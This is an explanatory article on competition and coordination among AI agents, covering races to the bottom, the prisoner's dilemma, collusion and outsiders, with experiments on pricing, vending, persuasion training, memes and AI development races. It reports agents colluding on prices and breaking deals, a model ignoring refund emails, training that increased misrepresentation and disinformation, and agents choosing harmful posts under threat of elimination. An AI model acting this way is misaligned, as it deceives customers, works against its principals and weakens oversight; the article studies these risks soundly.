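# Competition between AI agents: races to the bottom and the ability to coordinate

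## What it means for AI agents to compete and to coordinate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as setting prices or sending messages. Agents that work for different owners often compete for customers, votes or a share of some resource. This competition can turn into a race to the bottom, in which each party gives up a standard to gain an advantage, until all have given it up and the advantage is gone. Every party would do better if they all stopped. Whether AI agents could agree to stop is disputed. One argument that they could not is that someone outside the agreement can always undercut those who keep it, winning business with a lower price or a lower standard. The usual reply is that agents with shared goals would coordinate more easily.

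Pricing is the simplest case. Suppose two agents each run a vending machine in the same lobby and sell the same can, which costs them $1.00. Each day, a hundred customers will each pay up to $3.00 for a can. They buy from the cheaper machine and split evenly if the prices match. If both agents charge $3.00, each sells 50 cans and earns $100. If one drops its price to $2.90, it sells all 100 cans and earns $190, while its rival earns nothing. The rival can respond by charging $2.80, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the price is about a step above cost and another cut would no longer raise profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It ends at the competitive price, the one that results when each seller acts alone. The $3.00 price is the joint-monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit.

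Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran automated sellers through many rounds of this game in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Excluding one algorithm whose prices stayed near the ceiling against a copy of itself, 20 of 21 pairings of conventional learning algorithms finished close to cost after ten million rounds, as the theory predicts. Results varied more for agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In one set-up, the model read the raw price history, including its rival's prices, and named a single price every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In another, the model read a summary of its own past results and issued a new set of probabilities every 25 rounds, from which the software drew prices. Two of these agents competed prices down towards cost. The same kind of model can therefore end up at high prices or at prices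 near cost, depending on how the seller sets it up.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The price war has the structure of what game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row party's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

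If the other party cooperates, the row party gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other party defects, the row party gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it dominates cooperating, and the row party does not need to predict what the other will do. The table is symmetric, so defecting dominates for the other party too. Both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

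Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own. A party that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either party could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. The other two outcomes are not equilibria either, because the party that cooperates gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in this one each party gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

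The two vending machines fit this table if each agent can charge only $3.00 or $2.50. An agent earns $150 if it alone cuts its price, $100 if neither cuts, $75 if both cut, and nothing if only its rival cuts. These profits rank in the same order as the table's 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the agents can charge any price, no single price is best against every price the rival might charge, because the best reply is always to go just under the rival. But repeated undercutting still leaves both agents earning less than if they had both kept their prices high.

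Both players in the game already choose rationally, so smarter players would not automatically reach a better outcome. Promising to cooperate does not change the payoffs either. A player who breaks the promise still gets 5 rather than 3, unless something outside the table penalizes the breach. The table also describes a single encounter, whereas sellers meet every day and can reward or punish each other for what they did before.

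### Which side of the road

Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them has an incentive to exploit the others. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. If each gets 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, this is a pure coordination game with two equally good Nash equilibria. Neither driver gains by deviating from either one. The drivers can still crash, because they can't work out from the payoffs which equilibrium to expect.

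In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of whether models trained on different conventions could coordinate. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and a second copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models then had to clear the road together. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the models are old and were deliberately trained on clashing conventions, the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The test does show that two models can fail to coordinate even when each is competent by its own convention.

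Parties can largely avoid this kind of failure by communicating. As Hammond and colleagues point out, if the parties have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. The same announcement is worth little in the prisoner's dilemma, because a party that plans to defect would still want the other to believe it will cooperate.

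Competing AI agents coordinate when they choose actions jointly so that the group does better than if each chose alone. The term covers two problems, and a real agreement usually has to solve both. Sellers who want to keep prices up must first settle on one price among many, which is a matching problem. Holding to that price is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller could profit from a cut, so the fact that they settled on a price is no evidence that it will hold.

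### Agreements, cheaters and outsiders

An agreement here is any shared restraint, spoken or not, that benefits its members if enough of them keep it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) quotes the reasoning written by two pricing agents during play. In round 4, one planned to go "slightly below the opponent's" price if its rival raised it. By round 52, the other was holding at $1.65 while its rival charged around $1.60, and its stated reason was "avoiding price wars". Both prices were well below the $1.80 benchmark for full collusion, but something was keeping them from falling further.

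It is harder to say whether that something is an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) identifies collusion by how the agents would react to a price cut, and treats the price level as insufficient evidence. Two agents with high prices form a cartel only if, when one undercuts, the other would lower its own price enough that the first gains nothing. Two agents that have misread their market can charge the same high prices without being prepared to respond this way. By that test, the behavior of the agent at $1.65 only suggests collusion, since its notes show that it wanted to avoid a price war but not how it would have responded to being undercut.

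Two kinds of competitor can cause an agreement to fail, and the difference between them matters for the argument about undercutting. One is a cheater, a member who breaks the agreement. *Vending Times' AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an example. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had three models run rival vending machines through a simulated year: Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

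An outsider is a competitor who never joined the agreement. If a fourth machine arrives on the street in the seventh month, run by an agent that has seen none of the emails, that agent can undercut the minimum price without breaking any promise. The three members may not have known it would come, and they had no chance to bargain with it beforehand. They also cannot threaten to expel it. A cheater stood to gain from the agreement, so it has something to lose if the agreement collapses. An outsider can do best of all while the agreement stands, because it can sell below the price the members maintain. "Defector" covers both cheaters and outsiders where the difference does not matter.

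The argument that AI agents cannot stop a race to the bottom is mainly about outsiders, meaning agents that have not joined an agreement. A response that addresses only cheaters, such as evidence that members would keep their word, leaves most of the argument unanswered.

### Whose bottom?

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from a debate over American corporate law. In *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a Supreme Court case about Florida's licence fees for chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in part and described how states had dropped their limits on the size and powers of corporations. New Jersey offered looser rules, companies went there for their charters, and other industrial states followed to avoid losing revenue and control. In 1892, New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, arguing that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. "The race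 was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. William Cary, a law professor, revived the image in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article on Delaware and called for national standards of corporate governance.

New Jersey was more of an outsider than a cheater, because no compact bound it to the old limits. Observers also disagreed about whether the competition for charters was harmful. Brandeis thought it had hurt the public by concentrating wealth and power in giant companies, while others called it a race to efficiency.

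Whenever AI agents compete, it is unclear whether coordination would be better, because a failure to coordinate can hurt the agents and help others. Andon Labs, in a description that Futurism quotes from an earlier round of the vending contest, warned that putting the machines at one location "leads to price wars and tough strategy decisions". When two agents running vending machines cut their prices from $3.00 to just above cost, they lose nearly all their profit, but their customers save almost $2.00 a can.

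Agents can instead compete by misdescribing what they sell or by dropping refunds. Those standards protect buyers, so abandoning them harms buyers as well as any seller who would rather have stayed honest. *TechRepublic's Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives refund figures from the contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol broke the price floor. Claude Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it could see no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. Sellers evidently didn't need to withhold refunds to survive in that market, so Opus 5's behaviour is poor evidence that competition forced the standard down. It seems more likely that Opus 5 withheld refunds simply because it saw a way to save money.

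A failure to coordinate can also be good outside markets. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check or challenge another, and Hammond and colleagues note that these methods depend on the systems not hiding cooperation from the people in charge. Whether it is bad that a group of agents cannot hold an agreement therefore depends partly on how the agreement would affect everyone outside the group.

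### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide what can go wrong among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together, and conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to do so. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as between sellers in a market. It comes at the expense of someone outside the group, such as customers or the agents' principals (the people or firms the agents act for).

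The two games above model two failures of cooperation, miscoordination and conflict. Drivers who pick different sides of the road miscoordinate. An essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives a graver, hypothetical example, in which agents running a laboratory fail to coordinate on biosafety and accidentally release a pathogen. Its example of conflict, also hypothetical, is two states whose cyber agents, one attacking and one defending, each learn that aggression works and provoke each other into escalating attacks.

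Here, two agents have the same objective only if they rank all outcomes identically, as teammates do when they can only win or lose together. Two agents that want the same prize have different objectives if only one of them can win it.

"Conflict" also has a technical meaning. It is an outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, that could be made better for at least one of them without being made worse for any other. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, since both parties could move from 1 to 3. One-sided defection does not, because any change would leave the defector with less than 5. The term therefore fits the end of a race to the bottom, when everyone has dropped the standard, better than the moment when the first party drops it. Hammond and colleagues list a race to the bottom on legislation as an instance of conflict. They also cite experiments by Piatti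 and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54 per cent of the time. Those models date from 2024, so the figure is a baseline for that year and does not measure what agents can do now.

Two parties have nothing to coordinate over when one's gain is exactly the other's loss, and Hammond and colleagues exclude such cases from their category of cooperation failures. Few contests are purely zero-sum, however. Two campaign agents competing for a fixed number of votes cannot both gain votes, but both campaigns may prefer an honest contest to one in which each has to answer the other's lies.

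Whether something counts as conflict or collusion depends on whose interests are considered. A price war is conflict if only the sellers count. If customers count too, it is competition working as it should, and an agreement to end it is collusion. Which kind of failure is involved also affects what to expect from better AI. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, while conflict and collusion could grow worse with capability. This is a forecast, but the two games give it some support. Better communication solves the drivers' problem, but it doesn't change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and it may make it easier for sellers to fix a price.

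## When competition becomes a race to the bottom

Competition erodes some standards but not others, depending mostly on who bears the burden of maintaining them and who notices when they are dropped.

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms sharing a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month, including its own, so nobody earns anything if all of them pollute. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 if all of them filter. Then one owner, Steve, switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too. Once more than 300 farms have done so, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had when everyone filtered. Switching a filter back on would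 still cost its owner $300 and bring in $1, so nobody does it.

### What a race needs

Four conditions hold on the lake, and removing any one of them would stop the race.

Keeping the standard means running a filter that costs its owner $300 a month and saves that owner $1. If the filter cost 50 cents, every owner would run one out of self-interest.

In a race to the bottom, whoever picks the winner does not see the standard or does not value it. On the lake, fish buyers pick the winner, and they pay the same whether or not a farm filters. If they could tell the difference and paid a filtering farm an extra $350 a month, it would earn more than Steve, but an extra $100 would not be enough. Buyers have to value the standard at roughly what it costs to meet.

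Steve's waste does $1,000 of damage a month, but he bears only $1 of it and the rest falls on others. If each farm had its own pond, Steve would bear all the damage from his own waste, so he would lose $1,000 to save $300.

Finally, the winners replace the losers, or the losers copy the winners. If the other 999 owners are content with $699 and Steve can't buy them out, they keep their filters and Steve remains the only polluter.

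A party gains by dropping a standard if it saves more than its own share of the harm plus whatever it loses from people choosing a competitor instead. Steve saves $300, bears $1 of the harm and loses no one to competitors, so he gains by turning the filter off. A one-in-ten chance each month of a $5,000 fine would add an average monthly cost of $500, which is enough to make keeping the filter on the better choice for him.

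An AI agent that writes sales pitches can easily be in Steve's position. An honest description of a mediocre product loses sales. Shoppers can't test the product before buying it, and those misled by the pitch bear the loss. The agent's owner then retrains it on the pitches that sold. Refunds would shift some of the loss to the seller. If the marketplace checked claims before listing a product, shoppers would no longer be the only ones deciding which pitches succeed.

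### The California effect

American states competed to loosen their rules on company charters, but their limits on car exhaust became stricter. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law allowed California to set tighter exhaust limits than other states. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits. Once they had done the engineering, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level and let California go further again.

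The two cases differ in whether a company could avoid a strict state's rule by using a laxer state. A company with a New Jersey charter could still do business in New York, so New York gained little by being strict. But a carmaker could not sell a polluting car in California by building it elsewhere. California had in effect taken over part of the decision about which carmakers succeeded from car buyers, most of whom would not have paid much extra for cleaner exhaust.

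A strict standard only works this way if the market is too big to skip and someone can check compliance. Exhaust is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI agent has been honest with its customers. An agent that can reach the same customers through an unregulated marketplace can also avoid the standard, which makes it more like the companies that incorporated in New Jersey to escape stricter laws than the carmakers that had to meet California's emissions rules to sell there.

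### The argument from selection

Alexander thought the lake was one case of a very general process. Whenever a competition rewards one thing, somebody can get ahead by sacrificing something else for it. The rest have to follow or drop out, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. He named the process Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice.

Alexander also asked why the world had not already hit bottom, and gave four reasons. People often have spare resources, which they can use for things that do not help them compete. Physical limits also restrain competition; a factory owner, for example, has to let workers sleep. Firms and politicians compete to please customers and voters, which often means giving people what they want. And people coordinate, for example through governments. Alexander expected technology to weaken these restraints.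 AI agents could clearly weaken at least the physical limits, because they do not need sleep.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a race to the bottom might unfold among companies. In his story, companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems because automated firms are faster. These firms trade mainly with one another, and their business becomes too complicated for boards or regulators to follow. No company sets out to hurt anyone, but together they use up things people need to live, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch argues that repairing one company's AI would not help much, because competitors would take over the business of any company that slowed down.

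That may be right about the individual company, but the story holds only if the regulators who could impose a standard on all the companies at once have also lost track of what those companies are doing. If regulators can still inspect the companies and shut them out of the market, the situation looks more like that of California's cars.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put the argument in evolutionary terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI development has all three, since developers build many systems, base new ones on old ones, and spread the ones that do well. Hendrycks expects the traits that spread to include deception and power-seeking, because competing firms and armies will find it hard to hold back a system that wins.

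But selection need not favour dangerous traits. Dogs became tame because breeders could see tameness and wanted it. Developers and customers largely decide which AI systems spread, so Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if they can't recognise the dangerous traits or are under too much pressure to act on what they see. Either could be true, but that depends on the particular market and does not follow from evolution in general.

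*When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, a discussion from 2026, considers the more hopeful possibility that competition can produce recognisable values, as it partly produced human ones. People who deal with each other repeatedly and can choose their partners do better if others trust them, so honesty can benefit the honest person. In one small example, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to a standard by paying the refunds in its vending machine business, and it still won.

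How far this goes depends on how well the partners can judge quality. The economist George Akerlof showed why in a 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars will not sell, and the market fills up with bad cars. Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as remedies, since they give a seller something to lose. AI agents have little to lose so far. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that they enter a market with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

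Theory alone cannot settle this argument. The experiments are useful mainly because each includes some of the conditions for a race to the bottom and omits others.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a model to win affects its honesty. They used two small models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personal profiles, then commented on both and picked one.

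One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. The other, text feedback, did the same and also taught the model to predict what each audience member thought. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the test messages for problems, such as a pitch that contradicted the product description. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

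| Problem | Qwen, before training | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, before training | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
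| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou found that the problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, whichever training method they used. This happened even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, a model trained with text feedback praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

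The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts had the largest relative rise, nearly tripling from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent with text feedback. The largest absolute rise was in populism in Qwen's campaign statements, which went from 26.69 to 30.01 per cent with rejection fine-tuning. The paper's abstract also pairs some gains and harms that did not occur together. For example, the 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama with text feedback.

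Dishonesty and success mostly rose together, as they should if winning required dishonesty, but two cases don't fit. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but beat its untrained ones only 50.1 per cent of the time. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell, from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 with one training method and 5.53 with the other. Llama had started with the highest rate, and its posts evidently did not need that much disinformation to please this audience.

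The results depend a good deal on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19 and 18 per cent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Simulated buyers also make a race more likely than real ones would. They judge only the pitch and never receive the watch case, so they can't discover that it isn't silicone, send it back or warn anyone else. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This is good evidence that the persuasive gains carry over to human readers, but those readers didn't receive the products either. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication.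 If AI agents come to do people's shopping, however, simulated buyers may be fairly realistic.

Two eight-billion-parameter models are also weak evidence about much larger systems. And the experiment tested only part of a race, because each model competed against another version of its own message, and no rival firm responded by lowering its standards further. El and Zou found that copying winners can lower honesty when the people choosing see only the message, which is an important step in the argument that competition becomes a race to the bottom.

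### A tournament that harmful posts lost

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a contest in which causing harm could also hurt the competitor responsible. AI agents chose memes about real news events and posted them to simulated online communities to earn karma, a score based on votes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or presented fabricated claims as fact. A harmful post had a 30 per cent chance of removal, and the prompt included a warning that harmful memes might be removed.

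Ten agents, each running on a different model, played a tournament in which they could see one another's scores. The three that chose harmful memes least often finished at the top.

| Place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
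| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The pattern was less clear in the middle of the ranking, where Mistral Large came fourth although half its choices were harmful, ahead of two agents that chose harmful options 29.2 per cent of the time. The top three are also strong models that could have played better for other reasons. To allow for this, Sakib and colleagues replaced the results of each agent's harmful choices with its own average result from high-quality harmless memes. With this change, nine of the ten agents would have earned more.

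The condition missing here was that keeping the standard must put an agent at a disadvantage. A meme with a base score of *b*, posted to the right community, earned 6*b* karma. If moderators removed a harmful one, the agent earned nothing and lost 4*b*. With a 30% chance of removal, the expected value of a harmful meme was 0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*, half that of a harmless meme with the same base score. Harmful memes had higher base scores, averaging 850 against 757 for the best class of harmless ones, but the gap was far too small to make up the difference.

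Removal explains only part of this. In 39 of the 98 events, the best harmful meme would have earned less than the best harmless one even if moderators had removed nothing. In the other 59, the harmless meme was the better choice only because of removals. Without them, the tournament would have been more like Alexander's lake. Harmful memes became competitive once the chance of removal fell to a median of about 9 per cent.

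Moderation may not solve the problem, because the agents did not respond to it very sensibly. When Sakib and colleagues raised the chance of removal from 30 to 50 per cent and told the agents so, harmful choices did not fall. Agents also chose harmful memes in 63.3 per cent of rounds after a removal, compared with 34.5 per cent after a round without one. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the agents that post harmful memes most often are also likely to face more removals.

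In separate runs with a single agent, all ten models chose harmful memes more often when the prompt put them under economic pressure to survive, by 14.8 percentage points on average. A more controlled comparison on three models traced this to a rule that the agent would be eliminated if it missed its target. Even in calm wording, the rule raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent. Telling the agent to maximise karma did not raise it, and neither did threatening language or a higher target.

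The prospect of replacement led the agents to lower their standards, even though this lost them money. They seem to have believed that shocking content makes money. Whether such a mistake lasts depends on what happens to the agents that lose. If owners replaced their agents with copies of the tournament's winners, harmful posts would become rarer. The tournament had no such step, so its results showed which behaviour made money but not how that behaviour would spread.

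### The AI development race

In the fish farm example, the owner always gains $299 by dropping the standard. The choice is less clear in a race to develop AI, because a company that cuts corners may ruin itself. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this race into a game for pairs of people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play it in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

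Each round, two companies choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns more immediately. Against a Safe rival, a company earns 2.4 points by choosing Unsafe and 1.0 by choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earns 2.0 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. When the game ends, the company in front wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level.

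Only a company that wins the race or shares the prize risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for each race.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the maximum risk at 90 per cent, two companies that always play Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, it finishes half a step ahead, takes the whole prize and runs a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Its expected score is about 99, and its rival gets less than 9. But if both companies play Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 points, which makes this a race to the bottom. With the maximum risk at 10 per cent it isn't one, because two companies that always play Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly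 more than if they always played Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often human players chose Unsafe at the 60 and 90 per cent risk levels. In exploratory analyses, people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. Copying seems to have mattered more than the size of the risk.

The language models behaved very differently under the same payoffs. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The human average was 56 per cent. Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, so two copies of it raced only when racing did them little harm. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still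 played Unsafe about 70 per cent of the time at the highest risk.

Adding competitors did not reliably make the race worse. Pham and colleagues ran races of three, four and five companies with two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16 per cent with three companies, 27 with four and 22 with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87. Instructions had a much larger effect. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An owner may therefore be able to get restraint by asking for it, at least in this game, but asking for recklessness will probably work too.

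It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly in 97 per cent of tests, but worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent and an expected payoff in 17 per cent. A model that avoids the option labelled "Unsafe" may just be reacting to the word. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The game also leaves out harm to the public, which is what most people worry about in a real AI race.

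### The job queue

Anthropic's researchers saw a race develop without prices, customers or a prize. They asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number of requests. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

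The incentives resemble those on the lake. An agent that asks less often risks losing its place to one that asks more, while the congestion it causes falls mostly on the others. The system gave no advantage to an agent that held back. But this race to the bottom didn't require winners to replace losers. Anthropic presents the run as an example of conformity, in which agents built on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. When agents are this alike, many may drop a standard at about the same time.

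Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. A forum would let the agents agree to send requests more slowly, but every request they held back would leave more room for any agent that hadn't joined.

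## The argument that outsiders undo any agreement

The argument that competing agents cannot stop a race to the bottom extends the weakness of a truce in the job queue to competition in general. It has four premises:

1. Each agent gains by cheating on an agreement or by staying out of it.
2. Nobody can bind outsiders to the agreement or exclude them from the market.
3. Outsiders can take enough business to make restraint unprofitable for the members.
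4. Members then leave the agreement, or competitors who never kept it replace them.

If all four premises are true, no agreement lasts, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, an outsider might profit from staying out but take so little business that the members still keep to the agreement. Most of the premises are about amounts, such as how much a cheater gains or how many customers an outsider can serve, so a numerical example of a market helps to test them.

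### Four sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a suitable market, which Lee built for an experiment in which some language models kept prices high. Four sellers each offer one product, which costs 1.00 to make. The products are similar but not identical, like four brands of coffee, so a seller that charges a little more than the others loses some of its buyers and keeps the rest. The share of buyers who choose seller *i* in a round is

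*q*ᵢ = exp((*a* − *p*ᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((*a* − *p*ⱼ)/μ) + exp(*a*₀/μ)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the seller's price, and the sum covers all four sellers. The quality of each product, *a*, is 2, and the value of buying nothing, *a*₀, is 0. The parameter μ measures how much buyers' tastes differ. Lee sets it at 0.25; if it were closer to zero, nearly everyone would buy from the cheapest seller. A seller's profit is its price minus 1.00, multiplied by its share of buyers.

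When each of the four sellers acts alone, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.081 a round. At the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.201 a round, even though about 24 per cent of potential buyers buy nothing. The sellers therefore have good reason to agree on 2.05, but they may not be able to keep to it.

### Cheating and punishment

Cheating clearly pays if the sellers meet only once. Lee calculates that a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. Applying Lee's formula gives a most profitable price of about 1.605, at which the seller sells to 59 per cent of buyers and earns 0.355, while the earnings of each of the others fall to 0.103.

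If they meet again, the others can respond. Suppose that after any price cut they go back to 1.33 for good. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now. It is below 1 if the seller is impatient or thinks the market may close. A seller that keeps the agreement can expect a total of

0.201 / (1 − δ)

and a seller that cheats can expect

0.355 + 0.081 × δ / (1 − δ).

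The seller does better by keeping the agreement if δ is at least (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.081), or about 0.56. When δ is 0.9, keeping it is worth about 2.0 and cheating about 1.1. When δ is 0.5, keeping it is worth 0.40 and cheating 0.44, so the seller cheats.

This works without a signed agreement. The threat is also believable in one respect, because once everyone charges 1.33, no seller gains by charging a different price. But the sellers must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would all cheat in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before would then gain them nothing later, so they would cheat in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every round back to the first.

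The other sellers also have to notice the price cut. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, made this the central problem of collusion. He argued that a member who can secretly break an agreement will profit from doing so, so the members have to police it, mostly by finding out who has cut prices. In the four-seller market, if the others take two rounds to respond, the cheater collects 0.355 twice, and the weight needed to deter cheating rises from 0.56 to 0.75. If they take ten rounds, it rises to 0.94.

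Stigler calculated how likely rivals were to discover a secret discount. If each customer who receives it has a 1 per cent chance of letting a rival find out, a seller that gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and one that gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. He therefore expected sellers to keep to the agreed price with small buyers and secretly cut it for large ones. He also expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then sees what the others bid.

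When sellers cannot see one another's prices, they have to infer cheating from the customers they lose, though some would leave anyway. Stigler calculated how many extra sales a cheater could win before its rivals became suspicious. In a market with 100 established buyers, 95 per cent of whom normally return to the same seller, a cheater could take about 4.4 per cent of its average sales from each rival. That figure is the same with three sellers as with twenty, so the cheater's total gain rises from about 9 per cent with two rivals to about 84 per cent with nineteen. Agreements among many sellers are therefore harder to police, even when each seller watches its own customers just as closely.

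Repetition can deter cheating only where the members of an agreement can detect it. Agents that post prices on a public website are therefore easy to police. Agents that bargain privately with each customer are much harder to police, and so are agreements about honesty, because a seller rarely sees the pitches its rivals send.

### Three members and one outsider

Suppose three of Lee's four sellers bind themselves, by contract or otherwise, to the price that maximises their combined profit, and the fourth stays out and sets the price that is best for itself. The table gives each seller's profit once neither the members nor the outsiders want to change their prices. The first and last rows are Lee's benchmarks, and the middle two are calculated from the same formula.

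| Members | Members' price | Outsiders' price | Profit per member | Profit per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.33 | – | 0.081 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 2.05 | – | 0.201 | – |

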